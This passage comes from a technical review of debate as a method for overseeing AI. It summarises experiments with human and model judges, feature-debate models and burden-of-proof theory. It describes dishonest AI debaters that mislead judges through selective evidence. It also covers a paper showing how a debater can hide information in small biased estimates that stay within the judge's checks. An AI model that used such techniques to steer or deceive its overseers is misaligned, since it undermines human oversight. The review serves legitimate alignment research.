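| 60% sure | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| 75% sure | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| 75% sure | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

Neither the arguments nor the counterarguments had a significant effect. With the lower threshold, judges who read arguments were right 72.8% of the time before reading the counterarguments and 72.2% after. Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small benefit, but there is no sign of one in these figures.

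Poor writing was probably not the cause. Members of the research team rated a sample of arguments on a ten-point scale, and the average was above 7 for both sides. Most counterarguments responded to the argument they attacked, including 90% of those that supported the correct answer.

The team thinks the questions were part of the problem. When one answer was plainly false, honest writers could point to facts in the story, and dishonest ones had to lie or take facts out of context. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Writers could defend both answers to these questions, and the correct one was only better or more complete.

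One example concerns the main aim of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer is that it wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer adds that the masters are bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same lines, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The honest writer's best point was that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that a story leaves something out, so a judge who sees only quotations would have to take this claim on trust, while a judge with the text on screen can search for "bounty" in seconds.

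A judge who can read the source can also find some of the information an opponent would otherwise provide. In the hidden-story debates, an opponent could expose a misleading quotation by supplying the next sentence. Parrish and colleagues' judges could click on the quotation and read that sentence themselves.

Their results therefore don't conflict with the later finding that debate helps judges who can't see the story. Those judges began close to guessing and got all their evidence from the debaters, whereas the comparison group in the earlier study already had the story and the quotations from both sides. The formats also differed, because Michael and colleagues' judges could question the debaters and keep the debate going until they were satisfied.

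### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues wanted to know how much the hidden-story results depended on hiding the story. They considered that information gap artificial because future AI systems are likely to surpass people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what they have read. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to two possible answers.

- Three sets had a source text that only the debaters could read. These were QuALITY, a set of yes-or-no questions about short Wikipedia articles, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. For GPQA, the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the correct answer.
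- Five sets had no hidden text. They covered school and college subjects, common misconceptions, logic puzzles, the GPQA questions without the explanation, and arithmetic word problems whose two answers were short computer programs.
- One set combined college-level questions with images that the debaters and the judge could both see.

Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides for three rounds. When there was a source text, software verified the quotations. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's small Gemma 7B. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the questions with images. All of these models are now several generations old.

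When the experimenters assigned the positions, debate beat consultancy on every task. Previously, researchers had shown this only for QuALITY. The comparison with an unaided judge was less favorable to debate.

| Judge | Debate compared with no help, source text hidden | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
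| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, debate and no help did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.11).

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges for the tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so there was no ability gap. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later study on code and logic, also found that debate beats consultancy only when the judge is above some level of ability. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, debate had little or no benefit over no help. The one result at *p* = 0.037 is weak evidence because it was among several comparisons.

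Every judge, even Gemma 7B, was most accurate when it read the source text and answered without a debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that information is best used directly, even by a weak model. The result is less surprising for GPQA, where the text explained the correct answer. It doesn't show that a debate would be useless to a judge that has the text, because no judge in the study had both.

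Other results from the study fit the idea that judges relied on the debaters mainly for information. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate when a text was hidden from the judge, but persuasiveness mattered less on the other tasks. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on what debaters tell them when they can't learn it another way.

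The strongest judge also decided debates wrongly on problems where nothing was hidden. The team read 24 such debates, 12 about logic and 12 about common misconceptions. In 11 of the logic debates, the judge made a logical error of its own, although the losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's case. In half of the misconception debates, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater found a reading that suited its answer.

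Kenton and colleagues suspect that part of the problem is that models are mostly trained and tested on answering questions directly, which makes judging a debate a less familiar task. They propose training models to judge debates before anyone concludes that debate cannot beat an unaided answer.

### When the model chooses its own side

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers, with open debate, in which an opponent must defend the other answer. For this comparison, they reused sessions in which the model had been assigned the answer it preferred.

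The model's preferred answer was correct on 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions with images. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Open debate made judges much better at noticing when the model was wrong but somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If it is right 88% of the time, each point of accuracy lost on its correct answers cancels about seven gained on its mistakes (88/12 ≈ 7.3). At 71%, each point lost cancels only about two and a half. This may help explain why open consultancy gave more accurate verdicts overall on the hidden-text tasks, while on the other tasks the two methods were about equal for the strongest judge.

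A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be right 88% of the time on the hidden-text tasks. In an online discussion of the study, Fabien Roger, who proposed open consultancy, described the method as a way to find out what a model believes and wouldn't expect it to catch the model's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues replied that they wanted to know what feedback the judge would give in training. A judge who always agrees would reward a model's mistakes as much as its correct answers, and debate is meant to prevent that.

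### Retrieval or better judgment

These results support the common objection that the debaters in the hidden-story experiments may have served mainly as a search tool. If so, debaters whose only advantage over the judge is better reasoning would have no helpful passages to offer. Khan and colleagues accept that future models may surpass their human supervisors in ways besides knowing more. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan's team also tried debate on questions with nothing hidden and found it no better than asking the judge directly, though only with a judge as strong as the debaters.

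The objection probably explains most of the gain over an unaided judge. It explains less of the gain over consultancy, because human consultants quoted more than debaters did, yet judges were less accurate with consultants than with debaters. Double consultancy gives the judge a case for each answer but no rebuttal, and the figures that Arnesen and colleagues report for easy and hard questions help separate the value of hearing both cases from the value of rebuttal.

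| Questions | Single consultancy | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

On easy questions, nearly all of debate's lead comes from the judge seeing a second case. On hard questions, debate was 3.7 points more accurate than double consultancy. Rebuttal may matter more when the answer isn't obvious, but the debaters and consultants had also trained differently, so we can't attribute the gap to rebuttal alone.

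Even if the objection's premise is right, finding the right passage is valuable when the judge could read the source but has no time to. Parrish and colleagues had this in mind when they chose long stories as their test case instead of technical texts that only an expert could follow. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 20 minutes to read a 5,000-word story and more than 33 hours to read 500,000 words of company email. Reading a disputed passage and the text around it takes a minute or two in either case.

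An opponent who has read the same emails also makes the search more trustworthy, because they gain by producing any decisive message the other side leaves out. In Parrish and colleagues' study, the quotations that helped judges came from opposing writers, who each picked quotations to support one side.

For this reply to succeed, opposing searchers must also do better than a neutral one, and the evidence for that is thin. Parrish and colleagues did not test quotations chosen by a neutral reader. In the closest comparison, by Perez and colleagues, competing sentences beat a neutral program's selection by only 3.5 points. However, a neutral program has no incentive to hide anything, and the case for an opponent is stronger when the judge has reason to distrust the only searcher able to do the job.

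Even if the reply is correct, it supports using debate only on long documents. It gives no reason to expect that debate will help with a short proof that the judge can read in full but not follow.

### Having the text and having the time

Parrish and colleagues' judges had access to the whole story, but at 250 words a minute they could have read only about 375 words in 90 seconds, or 7.5% of a typical story. If one passage settled the question, a judge who read a random 7.5% of the story, and guessed between the two answers after missing that passage, would be right about 54% of the time. Judges with only the story did better, at 62.5% to 70.2%, presumably because they searched for key words and could rule out some answers as implausible.

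A judge can read about a quarter of a 5,000-word story in five minutes, and all of it in 20. An honest debater who points to the decisive passage saves the judge from searching for it, which helps most when time is short or the text is long. If the judge has 20 minutes, the story isn't really hidden, and the sensible comparison is between a judge who relies on the debate and one who reads the story.

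Arguments also take time to read. Two arguments of the maximum length, with three full quotations each, come to 2,500 characters, or about 450 words. Reading them thoroughly would have taken the whole 90 seconds and left judges no time for the story.

Most judges also stopped before the time limit, so they probably read less of the story than the limit would allow. In trials with a separate group, Parrish and colleagues varied the limit between 60 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. The extra time helped most when judges had only the story. Judges who spent longer on average were no more accurate, either. They earned money for each task, so they may have made more by finishing quickly than by checking carefully.

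Reading time rarely limits language models. Even Gemma 7B could take in a whole QuALITY story at once, so hiding the story from a model judge creates an unnecessary information gap. A better test would use a source too long for the judge to process, or one long enough that the judge overlooks things in it. None of the model judges in these experiments faced such a source.

### When a few look-ups make the judge worse

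A judge might look up a few disputed facts instead of reading the whole source or none of it. Marcellino (2026) tested this in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, using three invented worlds, each described in about a page. The 106 questions required the judge to combine several facts. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy relative to its rival's.

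Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, both given the description, debated for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate. It could then ask a fixed number of questions about claims in the debate. Another copy of the larger model, which had the description, answered whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

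| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 318 debates, except for the 20-question test, which used only 39. For the larger judge, a single question raised the number of wrong verdicts from about 6 to 28. The smaller judge had no 20-question test because that many questions filled its context window.

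Marcellino read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without questions but wrongly with them. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading answer about a true or nearly true claim. In one debate, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment and contained no mention of a dispute, but the answer was no, which damaged the honest side's case. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a sign that the whole argument was sound.

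In the simple model of occasional checks, checking never does harm because a check settles the question, but looking up one fact in a long argument usually doesn't settle it. Suppose a judge would be right with probability *b* without checking, and the answer favored by the check is right with probability *r*. A judge who always follows the check becomes less accurate whenever *r* is less than *b*. The larger judge was already right 98.1% of the time, so following even a fairly reliable check could make it less accurate.

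That starting figure is oddly high for a judge who knew nothing about the invented worlds. The answers themselves may have hinted at which one was correct. In the blockade example, the correct answer contains more specific figures. Marcellino reports no results for a judge who saw only the question and the two answers, so it is unclear how much of the 98.1% came from the debate. With harder questions, *b* would be lower and the same look-ups might help.

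The choice of what to look up may matter as much as the number of look-ups. In the cat-or-dog game, the debaters chose which pixel to reveal, and each knew which of the opponent's claims were false. Marcellino's judge had to pick a claim to check without knowing which one would decide the dispute. A debater who had read the description could have pointed the judge to the one sentence the opponent had misrepresented, but the experiment did not allow this.

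## Questions that a few short quotations cannot settle

A debater can point the judge to a decisive sentence only if the text contains one. Some answers depend on several facts together, and others depend on the whole text. Kovařík and Carey modelled what happens when debaters have space to show only some of the relevant facts.

### The feature-debate model

In a "feature debate", a long list of facts, or features, describes the world completely. Each feature has a value from 0 to 1. The true answer to the question is also a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of a claim, and it depends on some of the features. The game has five steps:

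1. Both debaters see every feature. The judge sees none of them but knows how likely each possible world is.
2. The debaters simultaneously choose answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂.
3. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed *N*. Chance decides who starts.
4. The judge uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out an expected answer, *b*, from the 2*N* revealed features.
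5. The first debater scores |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|, and the second scores the negative of that.

Each debater therefore wants *b* closer to their own answer than to the opponent's. If the answers are 1 and 0 and the judge ends at *b* = 0.8, the first debater scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

Debaters in this model cannot lie, but they can choose which features to show. The judge calculates perfectly but treats each feature as if it had turned up by chance.

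When each debater can reveal up to *N* features, debate finds the truth if the answer depends on *N* features or fewer. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, and nothing the opponent adds can change the result. If the answer depends on *N* + 1 features, the judge can end up certain of the wrong answer. The debaters can reveal 2*N* features between them, but the one arguing for the truth can reveal only *N*, and the opponent has no reason to reveal the missing one.

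### Unfair questions

Some questions take many facts to prove on one side and very few on the other. Suppose a claim is true only if *K* separate facts all hold, and the judge initially gives each an even chance. The debater defending the claim has to show all *K*. The opponent only has to avoid showing any of them. After *N* of the facts, the judge's belief in the claim is

2^(−(*K* − *N*)).

With *K* = 10, the judge starts out about 0.1% confident that the claim is true. Five facts raise this to 3%, eight to 25%, nine to 50% and all ten to 100%. An honest debater who can show only five of the ten facts therefore leaves the judge 97% sure that a true claim is false.

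If the judge gives each fact a starting probability of *p*, the judge's belief in the true answer is *p*^(*K* − *N*), where *K* − *N* is the number of missing facts. With even-odds facts, one missing fact leaves the judge undecided. Kovařík and Carey make the judge almost certain of the wrong answer by using facts that seem almost impossible in advance. At *p* = 1%, one missing fact leaves the judge 99% sure of the falsehood.

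Both results depend on the judge's naivety. If one of the ten facts were false, an opponent who had seen them all could show it to the judge and win immediately. A judge who thought about this would take the opponent's failure to show a false fact as strong evidence for the claim.

### Unstable questions

For other questions, any part of the evidence is useless without the rest. Imagine that two characters in a story share one key, which may or may not change hands in each chapter. Who has it at the end depends on whether the number of handovers is odd or even. If each chapter has a 50% chance of a handover, a judge who knows what happened in every chapter but one still has to give each character a 50% chance of having the key. In the model, the best answer for both debaters is then "50%", which is off by 50 percentage points whoever has the key.

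If handovers are rare, the judge is confident at every stage and often wrong. Each time a debater reveals a handover, the judge assumes it was the last and switches to the other character, so the verdict depends on which debater spoke last.

In a smaller example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witnesses' testimonies substantially contradict each other, but can investigate only one of the witnesses. The judge cannot detect a contradiction from one testimony alone. Deciding whether a character's account in the first chapter matches what happens in the last likewise requires evidence from both chapters.

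### Distracting evidence

A dishonest debater can also use up the honest debater's turns. Kovařík and Carey add an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix to a question. Neither affects the judge's belief at first. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. In a harsher version, the honest debater needs several facts to explain away one problem.

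For example, a dishonest debater might quote a character's sworn statement that he was abroad on the night of a murder. The honest debater may need one passage to show that the character was lying and another to show where he was. If the honest debater has six quotations, answering two such distractions would leave only two for the main case. Each distraction in effect adds to the facts the answer depends on, so a question that fits within the limit may no longer fit once the other debater raises objections.

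### Last-mover advantage as a warning sign

Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting bad debates by measuring the advantage of speaking last. Suppose the judge's final belief differs by *δ* depending on which debater goes last. Any answer between the two beliefs is then optimal for the debaters to choose, and at least one of these answers must be wrong by *δ*/2 or more. Even without knowing the correct answer, experimenters could run a debate in both orders and distrust it if the judge's two final beliefs are far apart.

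The pixel game fits this pattern, since the order of moves mattered much more without precommitment, when the honest debater also lost more often.

A small difference between the two speaking orders doesn't show that the judge is right. In the extreme case of the unfair question, the judge becomes certain of the wrong answer whichever side goes last. In the key example with even-odds handovers, the judge stays at 50% in either order. The test detects verdicts that another turn would change, but not verdicts that are consistently wrong. Real debates may also favor the first speaker, whose framing can influence how the judge hears the rest.

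### When separate pieces of evidence add up

Debate works better when each fact is independent evidence for one answer or the other, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are then a convenient measure of belief because the contributions of independent facts add up. A fact worth 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.6, and a fact worth 1.5 multiplies them by about 4.5. Each debater's best strategy is to show their strongest facts.

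Suppose the true side has ten facts worth 0.5 each, the false side has two worth 1.5 each, and the judge starts undecided. After the false side has shown both of its facts, it can fill its remaining turns with irrelevant ones.

| Facts shown by each side | Total for the truth | Total for the falsehood | Judge's belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12% |
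| 4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 27% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 73% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 88% |

The evidence as a whole favors the truth by 2.0, which corresponds to 88%, and the judge reaches that figure if each side can show ten facts. A short debate is worse than none. The judge is less accurate after two facts a side than after one, and it takes six a side to bring the judge back to 50%. Every statement in these debates is true. The false side benefits only from the length limit, because its evidence is concentrated in two strong facts while the true side's is spread over ten weak ones.

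A judge who allowed for how debaters select evidence could do better. In the third round, the false side has to show something irrelevant. If debaters present their best evidence first, the false side has run out of relevant facts, while the true side is still producing facts worth 0.5. Kovařík and Carey use the same best-first ordering to decide when a debate can end early. If a debater's latest fact was worth *s*, the next *n* can be worth at most *ns* in total. After three rounds the true side is behind by 1.5, so it needs more than three further facts to take the lead. If fewer than three rounds remain, stopping early gives the same wrong verdict as continuing.

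Adding up the evidence from several facts works only if the facts are independent. If ten quotations all show a character being rude to the same waiter, a judge who counted them as ten separate signs of a bad temper would be too confident.

Debate can also get close to the truth before the debaters have revealed everything, if a few features matter much more than the others. Kovařík and Carey prove this for a version in which each turn reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If the first feature can account for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth and so on, the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where *L* is a limit on how much the answer can vary and ⌊√*N*⌋ is the square root of *N* rounded down. After nine rounds, the error is at most an eighth of *L*. This guarantee doesn't hold when every feature matters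 equally, as in the key example.

### Claims about a whole text

Under the quotation limit that Michael and colleagues set, a debater could quote three or four decisive sentences from a story in a couple of turns. But to prove by quotation that a character never mentions the war, the debater would have to quote the whole story, which would take about 111 turns for a story of average length. The pixel debaters had the same difficulty when they could not reveal blank space.

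One consultancy shows how awkward this is in practice. The question was what the highest position held by any woman in "The Desert and the Stars" was. The correct answer was "servant" and the incorrect answer was "farmer", so the consultant defending "servant" had to show that no woman in the story farms. The consultant offered to paste the whole text, then discovered that it was 6,500 words long, not 6,500 characters. The consultant instead gave the judge what they said were the only mentions of farming, none of which involved women. The judge accepted this with 98% confidence, but added that "for all i know key ev could have been left out".

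Claims about tone or theme are hard to prove for a different reason. If one debater argues that a story is mostly hopeful and the other that it is mostly bleak, both can probably fill their quotation allowance with genuine passages. The correct answer depends on how common such passages are and how much they matter to the plot, which a selection of the best ones cannot show. A bleak story with two memorable moments of hope could look hopeful in a short debate, a problem similar to the example with ten weak facts and two strong ones.

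A question's wording doesn't always show how much evidence is needed to answer it. A few quotations about an invoice settled why Pashkov sold arms to the Cubans, even though that sounds like a question about character.

To assess a story's tone, a judge might do better to ask for passages that neither debater has chosen. After regular feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues noted that judges in consultancies could ask for text from randomly chosen parts of the story. If 70% of a story's passages are bleak, a random sample of five will be mostly bleak 84% of the time. Random passages are much less useful when one sentence settles the question, because the sample will probably miss that sentence.

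### Asking for a counterexample

As in the example of the hero's sister, the judge can provisionally accept a claim of absence and ask the opponent for a counterexample.

How much the judge should learn from silence depends on how good the opponent is at finding counterexamples. Suppose the opponent would find and show a mention with probability *s* if there were one. The opponent is silent with probability 1 − *s* if a mention exists, and always silent if none does. For a judge who starts undecided, silence therefore gives odds of

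1/(1 − *s*)

in favor of absence. At *s* = 0.9 the odds are 10 to 1, or 91%. At *s* = 0.5 they are only 2 to 1, and at *s* = 0.99 they are 100 to 1.

A judge with a prior opinion multiplies these figures by the starting odds, so ten-to-one evidence that can settle an open question may not overcome a strong prior belief. In the example with ten even-odds facts, the judge's odds on the claim after seeing five of them are 1 to 31. If the opponent would have exposed a false fact with probability *s* = 0.9, the opponent's silence raises the odds to 10 to 31, a probability of 24%. The claim would become as likely as not only if *s* were about 0.97.

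The method worked well in a debate about "Cosmic Yo-Yo", in which a woman named Starre claims to own an asteroid. The correct answer was that the law gives small asteroids to whoever is on them. In the opening statements, the dishonest debater, who argued that her grandfather had bought the asteroid, wrote that nothing in the story suggested its size mattered. The honest debater quoted Starre explaining that asteroids up to a certain size "belong to whoever happens to be on them". The judge's confidence in the correct answer rose immediately from 50% to 85%, and later to 99%.

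### When silence means less

An opponent may stay silent because they failed to find the evidence. In a long text, the character might refer to the war only once, without using the word "war". Suppose a searcher has an independent 50% chance of noticing each mention. If the text has one mention, the chance of finding at least one, *s*, is 0.5. If it has four, *s* is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. Silence is therefore good evidence that the character does not talk about the war often, but weak evidence that she never does. Missed evidence was also the most common problem in the failed human debates.

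Debaters can also disagree about whether something counts as a counterexample. Suppose one debater claims that a character never mentions the war, and the opponent quotes her remembering "the years when there was no butter". Software can verify that the quotation is genuine, but not that it refers to the war. Suppose also that an opponent can find a passage that looks relevant 90% of the time when there is a real mention and 30% of the time when there is none. If the two cases start out equally likely and the opponent finds nothing, the odds are 0.7 to 0.1, or 7 to 1, that there is no mention. If the opponent does produce a passage, the odds are 3 to 1 that there is a mention, which leaves a 25% chance that the original claim is true.

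Disputes of this kind came up in the debates about fiction. The dishonest debater in "Cosmic Yo-Yo" accepted that the quotation was genuine but replied that Starre was lying. The judge asked for evidence of this and received none. In another debate, the dishonest debater had to argue that the royal family were the only survivors of a people called the Uxen. The honest debater quoted a passage about maids at an auction, and the judge asked for proof that the maids were Uxen. The honest debater's reply didn't clearly establish this, but the dishonest debater then stopped offering evidence, and the judge chose the correct answer.

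Even an undisputed counterexample to one answer may not establish the other. One question about the story "Rx" asks for the specialties of two doctors. The answer marked correct was "unknown", and the alternative was blood and brain. Both were wrong, because the doctors' specialties in the story are medicine and surgery. The debater defending blood and brain quoted the passage that gives these specialties, which refuted "unknown" but did not support their own answer. With no evidence that either doctor specialized in brains, the judge defaulted to "unknown", which matched the answer key.

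Asking the opponent for a counterexample doesn't help when no single passage could be one. A cheerful scene doesn't refute the claim that a story is bleak, and one more scene in which a key changes hands doesn't show who ends up with it. A judge can ask the opponent for a better overall reading, but then has to compare two interpretations.

### Who has to prove what

Asking the opponent for a counterexample is one way of assigning the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Hay and Spier, in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat such rules as a way to reduce the cost of a trial. They mainly conclude that a well-assigned burden reduces how much information the parties have to send the court. This is why it makes sense to ask for one quotation about the war rather than the whole story to show that it contains none.

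The right rule also depends on what the parties know. Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, considers an arbitrator who must decide how much compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff. Both sides can submit verifiable evidence, but the arbitrator cannot verify how well informed they are. A party who submits nothing may have nothing to submit, so unraveling fails. Shin still finds equilibria in which the arbitrator can follow a simple rule based on probabilities. The rule has a parameter for uncertainty about how precise each side's information is, so the arbitrator knows how to adjust the rule when the parties' information changes.

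The formula for silence also has to account for how well informed the opponent is. Silence from an opponent who has searched the whole text should count for much more than silence from one who has skimmed it. A judge who can't tell which kind of opponent they face has to average over the two. If *s* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.99, an opponent with a real mention to find would stay silent 25.5% of the time, so silence gives odds of only about 4 to 1.

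*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. Even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, hearing both sides is strictly better. The advantage comes from assigning the burden of proof effectively, which lets the arbitrator learn as much as possible from contests that look inconclusive. This is a theoretical reason to prefer two opposing searchers to a neutral one, since nobody can infer anything from a neutral searcher's choice to stay silent. This reason applies only if the judge knows how to assign the burden.

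Michael and colleagues describe two ways to judge a debate. A cautious judge decides only when one side has positively proved its answer. In the original proposal, the judge treats an opponent's failure to refute a claim as proof. The cautious approach is safer with unreliable debaters but gives up much of the original proposal's power. Michael and colleagues expect judges to be able to rely more on missing refutations as debaters improve and as judges learn what to expect of them. The formula for silence connects the two approaches, because a judge who believes *s* is 0 learns nothing from silence, while one who believes it is 1 can treat silence as conclusive.

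Skilled debaters can exploit these rules. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses Gaskins's criticism that lawyers use the burden of proof to turn ignorance into an argument of the form "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". A dishonest debater could do the same by claiming something that no short quotation could refute, for example that a character secretly resents her brother throughout the story.

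An opponent might respond by accusing the other side of withholding evidence. *Adversarial disclosure with cross examination* finds that, without safeguards, letting one party challenge the other in this way makes a court's decisions worse. The court becomes less likely to rule wrongly for the challenged party but more likely to rule wrongly for the challenger. The challenger also has less reason to gather evidence, because attacking the other side's case may be enough to win. In debates over a text, one possible safeguard is to ignore such an accusation unless the accuser quotes the missing passage.

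### What experiments show about difficult questions

Nobody appears to have directly measured how a judge's accuracy changes with the amount of text an answer depends on. The available results address related questions.

Michael and colleagues excluded questions that a sentence or two of context could answer, and judges of human debates still usually chose correctly after seeing only a small part of each story. Needing more than two sentences is a weak requirement, though, and the exclusion left no narrower questions for comparison. The results show that brief quotations can often settle questions that readers consider broad, perhaps because a few key passages reveal the answer to someone who already knows the plot.

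Only 4% of the failed debates, which must be a single debate, involved an answer that required large inferences beyond the text. Another 8%, or two debates, depended on slight differences in meaning. These labels for causes of failure leave out the debates that judges decided correctly, so they can't show whether such questions are riskier than others. The same limitation applies to the failures that Khan and colleagues attributed to answers that were hard to support with quotations.

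Arnesen and colleagues found lower accuracy on hard questions, but they defined these as questions that the debater model got wrong before training. A question could be hard in this sense because answering it required the whole story, or because the model had misunderstood one sentence. An honest debater that doesn't know why its answer is correct may also fail to find the evidence, so the lower accuracy could reflect weaker debaters rather than too little room for quotations.

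Two of the published transcripts show judges rejecting a correct interpretation. In "The Avenger", the question was what the end of the text reveals about its opening scene, in which Robert has killed Peter. The correct answer was that Robert is logical but still has feelings about the killing. The honest debater quoted the opening, including "A tear was trickling down my cheek". The dishonest debater quoted a later scene in which Robert calls himself a being of logic who doesn't understand hate, fear, joy or love. The correct answer fits both passages, since Robert could describe himself this way and still cry. The judge complained that the honest debater relied on early information and assigned 70% to the wrong answer.

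That judge stopped after one round, so another exchange might have changed the verdict. Michael and colleagues present the debate as an example of stopping too soon, not of asking too broad a question.

The other debate was about the title of "Jupiter's Joke". The correct answer was that a man's sentence sends him to face supposedly deadly scorpion-like creatures who turn out to be less dangerous than people think. The incorrect answer was that the creatures are tricking him and plan to steal his emeralds and hold him for ransom. When the judge asked for evidence of the ransom plan, the dishonest debater admitted to having no direct evidence and said this was because the story was incomplete. A judge who put the burden of proof on the more specific claim might have rejected it then.

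But the honest debater had no decisive passage either. The story hardly discusses a joke, so the honest debater argued that the title referred to the irony of the whole plot. The judge noted that neither side could prove anything about a joke and assigned the wrong answer a 90% probability, mainly because the honest debater had misreported facts about the emeralds. When a question depends on interpretation, a judge may decide by which debater seems more trustworthy.

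A direct test would be fairly simple, because QuALITY's readers already rated how much of the text each question requires. Researchers could compare judge accuracy across these ratings while varying how much the debaters may quote. If each piece of evidence supports an answer independently, accuracy could fall at first and then recover as the quotation limit rises, as it does in the table above. If the answer depends on several facts in combination, accuracy might improve little until the limit allows debaters to quote all of them.

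Some knowledge may not fit into any debate of practical length. Michael and colleagues give the examples of an expert's intuition, knowledge of a language, and patterns learned from very many cases. A doctor may recognize a disease after seeing thousands of patients but be unable to point to a few cases that justify the diagnosis. Debaters with this kind of knowledge might be right and still have no short piece of evidence to present. The researchers suggest that such knowledge may need other methods.

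### Steering the judge with accurate statements

A length limit forces debaters to choose what to include, but they would have choices even without one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026) argues that even when accurate statements lead to a correct verdict, they can leave the judge with an impression that a debater chose for other reasons. There are usually many ways to win a debate, so a debater with a hidden aim can pick one that also serves that aim.

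Suppose several passages in a company's email each prove who approved a payment. A debater could choose the ones that also make an uninvolved colleague look dishonest. The judge would correctly decide who approved the payment but might end up distrusting the colleague. An opponent rewarded only for the verdict has no reason to correct that impression unless doing so would help win the debate.

The paper shows a version of this mathematically. One debater estimates a probability for each step of a long computation, and the other can stop the debate to dispute any estimate. The judge then checks the disputed estimate by sampling and rejects it only if it is off by more than a certain margin. Within that margin, the first debater can consistently shift the estimates up or down to signal a yes-or-no fact unrelated to the question. Small shifts do not affect who wins. Each round reveals only a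 little information, which grows with the square of the shift, but the total can increase in proportion to the number of rounds until the transcript reveals the whole fact.

As a partial remedy, the paper has the opponent also check for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, since repeated errors in the same direction are easier to detect together than one at a time. This check narrows the range of nudges a debater can make undetected, but it gives the judge more work. It limits this one strategy but cannot guarantee that a transcript conveys nothing beyond the verdict. The calculation also measures what someone could infer from the transcript, which may be more than a human judge would notice.

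## Narrowing a dispute to one step the judge can check

When a debate concerns a long calculation or proof, the judge may be able to see every step but not have time to check them all. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that perfect debaters can reduce even an extremely long argument to one step, and that a judge who checks only that step will reach the right answer.

### Problems that are easy to solve, easy to check or neither

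Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. One example is testing whether a number is prime.

NP contains the problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" answer in polynomial time if someone supplies the right evidence. For example, it may take a very long time to find out whether a school can fit its exams into ten time slots without a clash, but checking a proposed timetable is quick. Most researchers believe NP is larger than P, though nobody has proved it.

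PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out which player wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both play perfectly. A single sequence of moves can't confirm the answer, because a winning strategy must include a response to every move the opponent might make.

Irving and colleagues use these classes as an analogy for supervision. A person who can answer questions unaided can supervise an AI on problems in P, and a person who can recognize a good answer can supervise it on problems in NP. For debate, they prove that any problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally in a debate of polynomial length.

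The proof is short. By a standard result, any yes-or-no question *q* in PSPACE has the same answer as a statement of the form

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1,

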